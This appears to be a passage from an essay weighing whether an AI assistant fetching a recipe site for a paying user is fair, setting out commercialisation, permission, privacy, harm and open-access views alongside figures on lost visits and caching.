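Treating every fetch as the company's own commercial scraping would be too broad, because it would also cover a blind person's paid screen reader or a translation program. A browser that blocks advertisements costs the site a cent a visit, as the assistant does, so an objection based only on lost advertising would apply to both. The browser's user, however, at least sees the site's name and may come back.

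On the commercialisation view, the answer depends on what the company is selling. The reader would pay the same $20 if she asked only about train times, which suggests she is paying for a tool. A company that marketed its assistant as a way to get recipes from popular sites without the ads would be selling the recipes. Defenders of this view who want the site to be paid could ask for a share of revenue, but at the 2 percent that Indian radio stations paid, the site would get $800, less than a sixth of what it lost.

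The permission argument depends on whether the site has refused. The site's terms invite personal use, so a reader may reasonably think she can get help with it. If the site blocks the assistant by name in robots.txt, her request cannot supply the permission that the site withheld, and on this argument only a policy like Anthropic's is acceptable. The objection is weaker if the refusal was a hosting platform's default that the site's owner never saw.

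Someone who objects to collection on privacy grounds would mind the request about the rye loaf less than a request to find everything that the woman with coeliac disease has posted under her name. If the reader asked for that, the assistant might assemble in a minute a profile that no single page contains. The GDPR's household exemption may cover the reader, but according to its preamble, the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for such personal activities, so the company can be regulated for the same fetch.

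People who hold the harm view focus mainly on the $5,000 and would treat the assistant much like the free app, no matter who pressed the button. They would have little to object to if most users followed a link to the site or would never have found it otherwise.

People who think public pages are open to everyone would say the company doesn't need the reader's purpose to justify fetching the page, because it would be free to fetch it for itself. They might still object if the company copied the cook's prose into its answers, or got past a real barrier, as Reddit alleges in its suit against SerpApi and Perplexity.

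Storage and reuse could change several of these answers. Even an assistant that discards the page usually leaves its answer in the user's conversation history, which is close to Cablevision's one copy for each customer. Suppose the company instead saved each recipe the first time somebody asked for it and answered later users from that copy. It would send the site at most 5,000 requests instead of a million, which would cut the site's serving costs from $10 to five cents. The company would then hold the entire site, as the maker of the free dataset did, and could keep answering from recipes that the cooks had deleted. The site would still lose 500,000 visits, and its owner could no longer tell from the server's records how many people had used the recipes.
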